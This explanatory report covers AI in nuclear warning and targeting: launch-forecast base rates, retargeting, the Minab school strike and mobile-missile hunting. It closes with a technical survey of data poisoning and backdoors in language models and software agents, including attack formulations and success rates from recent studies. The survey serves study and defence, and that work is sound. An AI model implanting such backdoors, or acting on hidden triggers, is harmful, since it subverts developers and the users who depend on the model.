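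The KGB seems to have recognised part of the problem. Wolf notes that by August 1984, it was giving its field units assignments based on the list of indicators but withholding the list, partly to avoid boilerplate answers. Wolf adds that the KGB had set up a central RYAN division only that July and had not yet decided on its structure. This suggests that in 1983, Moscow was collecting warning signs before it had a settled method for assessing them.

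In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its commands practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year it included simulated messages taking NATO forces from normal readiness to general alert. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) found that Soviet forces suspended most flights in the region, moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them and put some aircraft on 10-minute readiness. It concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried that the exercise might be cover for an attack, although it could not tell how worried. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A realistic exercise would have produced many of the same warning signs as preparations for an attack.

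If PFIAB is right, American analysts also made a forecasting error in May and August 1984, when they said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. PFIAB objected to giving the president a single confident interpretation. It wanted analysts to estimate, for each major possibility, both the probability that it was true and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. A launch forecast that gives only a probability omits that risk.

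### Learning from cases that never happened

The KGB's specialists chose the factors in their model from an earlier war. A machine learning system would have to learn its weights from examples, and there are almost none. The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any. Developers could collect data on thousands of quiet days and on some crises that ended peacefully, but no state has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, which is the event they would want to forecast.

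The lack of attacks also makes it hard to estimate how likely one is. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear-armed state in 1949. If the chance of a nuclear attack between such states had been 1 in 10,000 on every day since then, the world would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. If the daily chance had been 1 in a million, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about 97 per cent. The record favours the lower estimate but does not rule out the higher one, which is a hundred times greater. The actual danger also rises and falls from one crisis to the next.

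Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, examples generated by a computer or invented by people. This works best where someone understands the process well enough to simulate it. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, writes that older missiles have extensive launch records, but that newer and less tested ones may require simulation. An engineer can calculate how a new missile's exhaust should look from orbit and compare the result with the next test launch, which could reveal errors in the simulation.

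A simulated decision to attack can't be checked in the same way. The simulator's designer has to choose, for example, whether a leader who feels cornered will back down or strike first. A model trained on 10,000 of these simulated crises could learn that assumption almost perfectly. It would also do well in a test on another 1,000 crises from the same simulator, but all the examples would reflect one person's theory of how leaders behave.

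Saltini, who favours a moratorium on putting neural networks into critical nuclear command systems, illustrates the danger with an invented crisis in 2029. An American detection system trained on synthetic data has detected every previous test launch. During a war over Taiwan, it reports that Chinese submarines have launched a barrage of missiles. The operator has no time for further checks, the United States launches a counterattack, and the warning turns out to be false. Some people later blame an unusual combination of a submarine drill and atmospheric conditions.

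Although the story is fiction, a perfect record of this kind could mislead real officers. A system that detected 100 out of 100 test launches might still miss up to about 3 per cent of launches, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The record would also not show how often the system reports a launch when there is none, which is the error in Saltini's scenario.

Exercises provide useful data on how forces move and communicate, but crews behave differently when they know what is coming. PFIAB notes that Soviet silo-based missiles launched within three minutes of the order in some exercises, but warns that the crews were expecting the order and could have reacted much more slowly in a real surprise attack. A model trained on those timings would probably overestimate how quickly the Soviet Union could respond.

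Developers also have to decide how to label military exercises in the training data. If they label every exercise as harmless, the model may learn to ignore an attack that starts as an exercise, the kind of attack Soviet leaders seem to have feared in 1983. If they use exercises as examples of attack preparations, the next large exercise may set off a false alarm. The developers' own expectations can influence the choice. Rautenbach warns that human bias in training could lead a system to give too much weight to an adversary's routine activity and predict an attack that is not coming.

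### How well conflict forecasting works

Forecasters of coups, civil wars and invasions have far more past cases to draw on than forecasters of nuclear launches. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute reviewed this work and interviewed officials, academics and companies. Their report, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints.

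The reviewed systems gave less advance warning when their forecasts were more detailed. Some rated a country's general risk of instability, in certain cases up to two years ahead. Others forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election, weeks or months in advance. Models that predicted where an event would happen usually did so a week or less ahead. A useful launch forecast would resemble this last group, because leaders would need to know who was likely to attack and roughly when.

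Balakrishnan and colleagues mention reports that the company Rhombus Power predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that the US military's Raven Sentry system predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Both were easier to predict than a nuclear launch would be. The Taliban attacked often, which gave the developers many examples, and Russia spent months massing troops and vehicles where satellites could see them. An adversary with missiles on alert might provide neither many past attacks to learn from nor months of visible preparation.

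Forecasting systems are also difficult to compare because their developers use different measures of performance. The ViEWS competition attempted a direct comparison by testing models of conflict in Africa against one another. Even on a common measure, a model can score well by repeating the recent past and still miss the start of new wars, because a country at war this month will usually be at war next month. Simple accuracy is useless for judging predictions of nuclear attack, since a program that had predicted "no nuclear attack between nuclear-armed states" every day since 1949 would have been right every time. A better test would count missed attacks and false alarms separately, but nobody can measure the share of attacks a system misses when none have occurred.

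Balakrishnan and colleagues identify poor data and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders as the two main obstacles. They contrast conflict with weather, where even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that forecasters understand well. They would like tens of thousands of samples, but existing conflict datasets contain hundreds at best. They also consider it a critical challenge to identify data that someone has deliberately hidden, poisoned or corrupted. For the near future, they see more promise in tracking signs of risk and working out what might follow a sudden shock. They expect analysts to treat the results as one source of information among several.

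AI has improved greatly since that assessment appeared in April 2025, which anticipated rapid change. Newer models can read far more intelligence and may notice connections that analysts miss. But they have no more past nuclear attacks to learn from than older models did, and no model can detect a decision that a leader has not yet made.

Language models also make it easy to mistake invented events for evidence. Suppose an analyst asks a model for 100 accounts of how a crisis might develop, and 30 of them end in nuclear war. The analyst might take this as a 30 per cent chance of war, although the figure reflects only what the model tends to write. Its accounts may lean towards escalation, because strategists and historians write more about wars and near misses than about disputes that officials quietly settled. If a government raised its alert level because of such a forecast, its adversary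 might do the same, and the next forecast would include that alert as new evidence of danger.

### What a single alarm would mean

Suppose a system did forecast attacks well. The following figures are illustrative. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system raises an alarm on 99 per cent of the days when an attack is coming, and a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the days when none is.

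Over 10 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would warn of 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Of the 10,099 alarms, 99 would be real, so a single alarm would mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack. An officer who knew only that the system caught 99 per cent of attacks might easily assume that an alarm was 99 per cent certain, which would overstate the chance of attack by a factor of about 100.

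The alarm would still raise the estimated chance of attack about a thousandfold, which would be a good reason to check other sources. A second, independent alarm would raise it much further. But a leader who treated one alarm as proof would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

| Change to the illustrative figures | Chance that one alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 per cent |
| The system detects every attack | About 1 per cent |
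| False alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 a day | About 9 per cent |
| The daily chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 | About 9 per cent |
| The daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis | About 50 per cent |

Better detection barely changes the result, because the system already catches nearly every attack. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The daily chance of attack matters as much as the false-alarm rate, and it is the figure developers are least able to measure.

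The last row is probably too optimistic about the system. In a severe crisis, the adversary's forces would move, disperse and raise their readiness even if its leaders had no plan to attack. If this made false alarms ten times as common, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from about 50 per cent back to about 9 per cent. Developers could not estimate that increase from quiet days alone, and they have data from only a few past nuclear crises.

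## Dynamic retargeting

Dynamic retargeting, which some sources call adaptive targeting, means reassigning weapons to new or moved targets during a crisis or war as intelligence changes. It can draw on the same intelligence as a launch forecast. Suppose satellites show that an adversary's missile brigade has left its base for a nearby forest, while an American plan still assigns a warhead to the empty base. Planners could then retarget the warhead to the forest.

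Peacetime war planning also matches weapons to targets, but staff have months to check each target. A president who picks a plan from the nuclear football is choosing among target lists that staff finished earlier. Authorising a launch is a separate decision from retargeting, since a missile can receive a new target without being launched. In-flight guidance only keeps a missile on course for coordinates it already holds. Nobody can retarget or recall an American ICBM after launch, whereas a bomber crew can receive new orders on the way.

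Choosing an option can require retargeting. If the president asks for an alternative to the prepared plans, Strategic Command may have to reassign weapons from one target to another.

### From 20 hours to a few minutes

Before the mid-1970s, changing a Minuteman missile's target usually took hours because technicians had to load new guidance data at its silo. The Command Data Buffer let crews send the data by cable from their launch control centres, and the Air Force had it working at every Minuteman III base by August 1977. Crews then needed 30 minutes to retarget one missile and more than 20 hours to retarget the whole force. These figures are consistent if each squadron retargeted its 50 missiles one at a time, which would take 25 hours.

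Its replacement, the Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting System (REACT), arrived in the mid-1990s. It cut retargeting time to a few minutes for one missile and less than 10 hours for the whole force. It also receives targeting data from higher headquarters over a secure link, so crews do not have to type it in. The published times appear to come from a 2007 newsletter for missile veterans, not an official test report, so they are probably round numbers.

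If a crew using the older system had begun retargeting when satellites first detected Russian ICBMs, it would have finished at about the time the warheads arrived. With REACT, a crew could in principle change a target and still launch before the warheads arrived.

But before the data can be loaded, planners have to choose a weapon, work out its route and timing, and make sure it will not interfere with other strikes. According to leaked excerpts from the 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, planning an attack on one new target took 12 to 48 hours, depending on the weapon. Saving another minute in the launch centre would have made little difference. General Cotton hoped to cut this planning from hours to minutes.

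The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had taken up the problem by the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs on road vehicles and trains. Its Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment explored how AI could turn reconnaissance data into new nuclear strike plans. AI then mostly meant programs that applied rules written by experts, so the goal predates the use of machine learning to pursue it.

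After the Cold War, American planners could no longer prepare mainly for one enormous nuclear exchange with one adversary. Their central war plan had taken well over a year to revise. During the 1990s, Strategic Command began moving towards adaptive planning, in which staff update the main plan continually and write smaller plans at short notice.

In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by 30 May that year. Crews left some missiles without a target and aimed the Minuteman IIIs, which always need one, at the open ocean. The accord reduced the damage an accidental launch could do, but either side could reverse it quickly. Russian generals told an American television programme that they could restore the old targets within minutes. In 1997, Representative Curt Weldon put the transcript into the Congressional Record and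 pointed out that nobody could verify the change. Satellites can photograph bombers leaving an airfield but not the coordinates stored in a missile. An adversary would therefore have to guess at any American retargeting during a crisis.

### The retargeting loop

Saltini and colleagues give the fullest public description of how machine learning might be used in retargeting, in a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology. They describe targeting as a cycle in which the results of each strike update the information used for the next. They acknowledge that they "connected the dots" from open sources. They expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, and secondarily for targeting.

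| Stage | What happens | Where learning could enter | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | Staff record where targets are and what is known about them | Finding new or altered sites in satellite images | Conventional databases exist; the nuclear target list is secret |
| New intelligence | Satellites, drones and ground sensors report changes | Recognising a mobile launcher | Conventional forces use such software; nuclear use is an inference |
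| Re-ranking | Software reorders targets by threat, importance and position | Estimating those values and suggesting a weapon | An inference for nuclear forces |
| Human approval | Officers review the changes and the data behind them | Preparing the summary that officers read | American policy keeps nuclear decisions with people |
| Transmission | Secure links carry new targets to crews | Choosing a route through a damaged network | REACT is in service; learning software is not known to be part of it |
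| Damage assessment | Images and sensors show what a strike destroyed | Judging damage from images | An established task; learning for nuclear strikes is an inference |

Re-ranking targets does not require machine learning. A planner could instead write a simple rule that scores each target by multiplying its importance by the chance that it is still there and the chance that the weapon would destroy it if it is. In an invented example, a mobile launcher with an importance of 10, a 30 per cent chance of still being there and a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed if it is would score 2.7. An airfield with an importance of 4 is certain to be there and has the same 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, so it would score 3.6 and rank higher.

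Suppose a learned model processes new images and raises its estimate of the chance that the launcher is in the forest to 60 per cent. The launcher's score doubles to 5.4 and it moves ahead of the airfield. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with the scoring rule, because the ranking depends on a single estimate, and how the model reached that estimate is much harder to inspect.

In the primer's account, the system automatically adjusts the priority list as it detects changes, and officers approve the adjustments before anyone acts on them. AI might also prepare the technical details needed for firing. The officers' screens would show the data behind each ranking, which would help them question a target at the top of the list but would help less with one that had dropped too far down the list for them to see. If the data came from the same database that had caused the software's error, rereading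 it would not reveal the mistake.

Errors in damage assessment can also feed back into targeting. If software mistook a burning decoy for a destroyed launcher, it might remove the real launcher from the target list. If it failed to recognise real damage, it might recommend striking the same place again. In Saltini and colleagues' account, intelligence analysts review this information, but in a nuclear war the analysts, satellites and communications might not survive.

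The evidence that American nuclear forces will use AI for dynamic retargeting is indirect. Saltini and colleagues interpret the term "adaptive nuclear planning" in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review as referring to a move towards AI tools that continually generate and reorder strike options. But the term does not refer to a specific technology, and planners were already adapting plans in the 1990s. Faster rule-based software could provide much of the same flexibility.

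### What happened at Minab

Public experience of rapid targeting with AI comes from conventional forces. In June 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one such tool and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. If a tool can produce an option in seconds, checking the target will usually take longer than finding it.

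The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 already relied on AI. According to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports decisions, identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

That morning, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at 10.45, an hour after the first air strikes on the country, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The local prosecutor's final figure is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while Iranian state media reported 168.

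The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from that month that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections of 3 November. Most of what is known about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed officials.

Their accounts agree that the target data was out of date. In WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the preliminary finding said that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used coordinates based on old Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty, reports that satellite images show a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

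A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not simply missed the compound, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the report.

Analysts had apparently noticed that the site had changed, but the information never reached the main targeting database, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* similarly describes an analyst's note that was missed and systems that did not share data.

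Officials may also have had a later chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored the targeting platform's alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the software correctly flagged the data as old and people chose to go ahead.

AI's role is much less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It added that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder describes a larger role, stating that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes that Claude or Maven suggested the school as a target.

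Bloomberg's sources later said the unpublished inquiry found an overreliance on AI, along with the flawed intelligence. Without the report, it is unclear whether that means software recommended the school, officers trusted an AI-assisted review that missed the error, or AI produced targets faster than people could check them.

Minab is also imperfect evidence about dynamic retargeting. The school was probably on a target list prepared beforehand, judging by how early in the war the strike came. The error was in the database, so it could have affected a slow plan or a fast one. Faster targeting would mainly leave less time to find it. No public account blames tampering, but deliberately false data could send a weapon to the wrong place in the same way.

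After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which built Maven, made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also relies on Bloomberg, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases.

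Analysts also use more public information now. That could have helped at Minab, where the school had a website and was active on social media. It would help less with nuclear targets, since governments have good reason to keep their missile sites off the internet.

### Tracking mobile missiles

A school stays in one place for years, so there is time to update a database. Russia, China and North Korea put some of their nuclear missiles on road vehicles because an adversary's information about where they are then goes out of date within minutes.

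Suppose a satellite spots a launcher just before it drives away. The launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and one warhead would destroy it anywhere within 5 kilometres of the explosion. The area where the launcher might be grows with the square of the delay. These figures are invented, and covering a real area without gaps would take more warheads than the table shows.

| Minutes to retarget | Minutes of flight | Distance the launcher could travel | Minimum number of warheads |
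|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 km | 64 |
| 5 | 30 | 23 km | 22 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 km | 16 |
| 0 | 15 | 10 km | 4 |

Cutting the retargeting time from 30 minutes to 5 reduces the number of warheads needed by about two-thirds. Removing the last 5 minutes saves only six more, because most of the remaining delay is the missile's flight time. After that, the attacker would gain more by firing from closer or by knowing where the launcher was going.

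Machine learning might help with the second. It could search satellite images for launchers much faster than human analysts, making the last sighting more recent. It could also learn which roads and hiding places crews tend to use. If it could rule out three-quarters of the area in the table's third row, the number of warheads needed would fall from 16 to 4, the same reduction as from halving the flight time.

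Many strategists regard the ability to track and destroy mobile missiles as dangerous. A country keeps such missiles so that some will survive an attack and can be used to retaliate. If its leaders believed that an adversary had this ability, they might fear losing the missiles before they could use them. In a crisis, they might send launchers out earlier, let local commanders decide when to fire, or launch on a doubtful warning.

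This argument depends on what the leaders believe, so it holds even if the tracking doesn't work. They cannot see whether American missiles have new targets, and a promise not to hunt their launchers would be as hard to verify as the 1994 accord. A conventional war could make the problem worse, because some launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional missiles. Saltini and colleagues warn that such overlaps make it hard for an adversary to tell what kind of operation it faces. An air campaign against conventional launchers might look like the start of an attack on the nuclear force.

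### Decoys, concealment and submarines

Finding some launchers is much easier than finding all of them. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, about five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying every launcher would be only 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all would rise to 37 per cent, but attacking would still be very dangerous because a single surviving launcher could destroy a city.

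Small forces are more exposed. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 10 launchers would have a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. These calculations assume that each launcher survives or dies independently. If one kind of camouflage could defeat the tracking software everywhere, many launchers might survive together.

The record of hunting mobile missiles is poor. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles and their launchers. A postwar American survey found no indisputable proof that the aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Iraqi crews hid between launches, and some of the targets that pilots reported destroying were probably decoys or ordinary trucks.

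Sensors have improved greatly since then. Radar satellites can now take pictures at night and through cloud, and software can compare each image with earlier ones. But defenders can adapt by moving launchers when satellites are out of view, keeping them in tunnels, or building decoys that resemble what a trained model has learned to recognise. Tunnels are still vulnerable because their entrances stay in one place and a launcher has to come out to fire.

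Decoys help retaliatory forces survive, but they don't necessarily reassure the leaders who rely on them. A government can test its decoys against its own software and still not know whether they would fool an adversary's, so its leaders might fear an attack that would fail.

Submarines provide a stronger reason to wait because they are hard to find on patrol. A country with several at sea could retaliate even if it lost every launcher on land. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have such forces, and China has a growing one. North Korea and Pakistan have no comparable fleet. The pressure to fire early would therefore be greatest in countries with few launchers and no such fleet, which may also have the fewest satellites and radars to check whether an attack is real.

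## Data poisoning: definition, methods and experimental results

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data so that the trained model errs in a way that serves the attacker. An out-of-date target record apparently led to the strike on the school at Minab. Even if an adversary had planted that record, it would not have been data poisoning, provided that people and software only looked up targets in the database and no model was trained on it.

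### What counts as poisoning

People often confuse data poisoning with the events in this table. The examples are invented.

| Event | Example | Why it is not data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input deception | A crew disguises a launcher so that a trained model takes it for a lorry | The training data stay the same |
| Spoofed sensor | A transmitter sends false echoes to a radar | The false signal reaches a model that has already finished training |
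| Prompt injection | Someone hides an instruction in a document that a language model will read | The text affects the model only while it is reading |
| Stolen weights | A spy copies a model | The original model does not change, although the thief can study the copy to plan other attacks |
| Altered weights | An insider edits the numbers in a finished model | The change bypasses the training data |
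| Honest error | A tired analyst labels a missile launch as a wildfire | Nobody intended the mistake |

A spoofed radar signal is both input deception and data poisoning if the attacker expects the radar's operators to save the false echoes and train the next model on them.

Published sources define data poisoning differently. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting tampered models, separates poisoned data from "model poisoning", in which an attacker changes the training algorithm or the weights directly. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, uses "data poisoning" more broadly, to include an attack that plants false documents where a language model looks up facts. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five documents per question, without changing the model's weights. *Adversarial Attacks*, a policy article on the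 Canadian armed forces, gives "poisoning" data as an example of deceptive input.

Data poisoning leaves a fault in the model that lasts until someone retrains or replaces it, while the effect of input deception ends when the false input stops.

In a harder case, every training record is accurate. Suppose an adversary knows that a rival is training a model to recognise preparations for an attack. Every spring, the adversary disperses its mobile missiles as it would before a real attack, then brings them home. The rival's satellites record the movements accurately, analysts correctly label each one as an exercise, and the model learns that dispersal is harmless.

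Holding exercises in order to change what a rival's model learns is data poisoning, even if the resulting data is accurate. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) likewise assumes an attacker who can add examples but cannot alter existing ones. If the adversary had held the same exercises only to train its crews, the model would have learned the same wrong lesson without any poisoning. The rival might never find out why the exercises were held, and checking the records for tampering would not help. The method is slow, because a few exercises a year would add only a few examples, and each one would show the rival how the missiles really disperse.

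### The attacker's problem

An attacker has to find a limited set of changes to the training data that will make the finished model behave as the attacker wants. For an attacker who adds examples, this is an optimisation problem with two levels:

Attacker: choose P to maximise A(θ(P)), subject to |P| ≤ εn and P ⊆ F

Developer: θ(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over every (x, y) in C ∪ P

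- x is an input, such as an infrared recording, and y is its label.
- C is the clean training data, and n is the number of examples in it.
- P is the set of poisoned examples, and |P| is how many there are.
- ε is the attacker's budget. If ε is 0.03, the attacker can add three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.
- F is the set of examples that would pass the developer's checks.
- θ stands for the model's weights, and ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how wrong a model with those weights is about one example.
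- θ(P) is the set of weights that training produces from C and P together.
- A is a score for how well the resulting model serves the attacker.

The developer's line describes ordinary training. The attacker controls only P and has to anticipate how it will affect the trained model. To cause general damage, the attacker would set A to the model's average error on new, clean examples. To cause one particular mistake, the attacker would choose an A that is high when the model makes that mistake.

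In a toy model, training averages the brightness of 100 harmless recordings and of 100 launches, and the model raises an alert for anything brighter than the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages are 20 and 80, the threshold is 50. An attacker adds ten recordings with a brightness of 100 and labels them harmless, so ε is 0.05. The harmless average rises to about 27 and the threshold to about 54, and the model now misses a faint launch with a brightness of 53. If the developer rejects any recording labelled harmless that is brighter than 60, the attacker's ten recordings can raise the threshold only to about 52, so the model still detects the launch.

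An attacker cannot work out the answer as easily for a large model, because testing each possible P exactly would mean retraining the model. Researchers instead use approximations, often calculated on a copy of the model or a similar one. For simple models, Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to calculate an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack within the budget. The calculation assumes that the dataset is large and that unusual clean examples have little effect on the model.

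### Four forms of poisoning

Textbook accounts distinguish attacks by the error they cause and by whether the poisoned examples carry true labels.

| Form | Effect on the model | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | It makes more mistakes in general | For the strongest attacks, the training method and the clean data |
| Targeted | It is wrong about a chosen input and normal otherwise | What that input will look like, and usually enough about the model to build a similar one |
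| Correctly labelled | It is wrong about a chosen input or trigger, although every label in the data is true | Usually how the model, or a similar one, represents its inputs |
| Backdoor | It is wrong only when a chosen trigger is present | A trigger that can appear in both the training data and later inputs, but often little about the model |

Indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest to notice, since a test on trustworthy data would show the loss of accuracy. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the training method and the clean data. They argue that a developer should not rely on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often work out the details.

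*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) contrasts "clean-label" attacks, which leave the true label in place, with "dirty-label" attacks, which replace it. In a typical clean-label attack, someone alters a picture of a lorry so slightly that a person still sees a lorry, but the picture produces almost the same numbers inside the model as a picture of a particular missile launcher. Training on the altered picture with the label "lorry" makes the model more likely to call that launcher a lorry. Checking every picture against its label would not reveal the attack, because the labels are correct.

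*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) is an early account of backdoor attacks, which have two stages. The attacker first adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger with the desired answer, and later gives the trained model an input that contains the trigger. Researchers report how often the trigger works and how accurate the model is without it. A successful backdoor scores highly on both, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it.

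### Early experiments

Steinhardt and colleagues tested simple classifiers on film reviews, on handwritten ones and sevens, and on photographs of dogs and fish. Before training, a filter discarded examples far from their class average. For the film reviews, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. For the two image datasets, the error rate stayed at or below 4 per cent even with 30 per cent poisoned data. The reviews were easier to attack because text has many irrelevant features, which gave the attacker more ways to build harmful examples that passed the filter.

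The image datasets resisted poisoning so well partly because the filter used the true average of each class, which no real developer would know. A more realistic filter estimated the averages from data that included the poison, so an attacker with 30 per cent poison could shift them and raise the error rate on the handwritten digits to 40 per cent. With 5 per cent poison or less, both image datasets still resisted the attack.

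Later work raised doubts about attacks on larger image models. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt four published attacks and averaged the results over 100 trials. Under conditions close to the original ones, two targeted attacks succeeded 92 and 88 per cent of the time. These rates fell to 51 and 19 per cent with data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. The success rate of a backdoor attack fell from 69 per cent to as low as 18 per cent against a more widely used type of network. Some of the poisoned images were meant to look normal but were visibly altered, including a picture of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

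Schwarzschild and colleagues also objected to the practice of reporting the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the dataset. They found that the same percentage could produce very different attack success rates in datasets of different sizes.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, large datasets offer some protection, because an attacker has to plant more poison as the clean data grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on language models in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models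 proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest models. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adapt a model with a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on a backdoor that caused a model to answer harmful requests.

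*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and proportion of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. The backdoor was designed to make a software agent take a hidden, harmful action when a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning never implanted it with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended largely on chance. The success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent across four runs that differed only in their random starting point. In this study the attacker trains the model, so the results do not show whether an outsider could insert the poisoned examples.

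The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every behaviour. It also came from models that had not gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a usable product. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test realistic post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text for models of different sizes, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command for 92.7 per cent of requests, and the smallest, with 600 million weights, did so for 13.1 per cent. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

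Those success rates required roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents. With a rarer trigger, the attack succeeded on 20 per cent of requests to one 4-billion-weight model poisoned with that many documents, and on 1.4 per cent of requests to another poisoned with 2,500. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and had a far weaker effect. This attack was harder because the model had to learn a specific action and retain it through several more stages of training.

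Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read handwritten digits using data that included 500 poisoned images, each with a white patch and the false label "7". With little other data, the patch made the model misread other digits as sevens 9.8 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 60.5 per cent after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch. They argue that the poisoned images alone left it unclear whether the patch or the digits accounted for the label, whereas the clean images showed the same digits with their normal labels, which made the patch the likely cause.

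In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues poisoned a model with lists of numbers that gave no visible sign of their effect. A language model instructed to reply only in German wrote the 5,000 lists in response to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the copy replied in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael. This kind of transfer through unrelated data is known to work only between copies of the same model. In this experiment too, the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the researchers added.

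The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from backdoor attacks. The number probably matters more because the trigger rarely appears in clean data, so clean examples do little to counteract the poisoned ones. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a targeted attack on models that write out their reasoning, in which the success rate rose from 0 to more than 80 per cent as the poisoned share rose to 2 per cent. If the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned examples also rose, so either could explain the result.

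Researchers still describe the damage from indiscriminate poisoning in terms of the share of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares of language models' training text and compared each model with one trained on clean text. The relative loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If poison changed training in a mathematically smooth way, a would generally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The experiments gave fractional values of a, which changed with model size and training length. The researchers did not test whether the number of corrupted examples would predict the damage better.

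### Radar, infrared and satellite images

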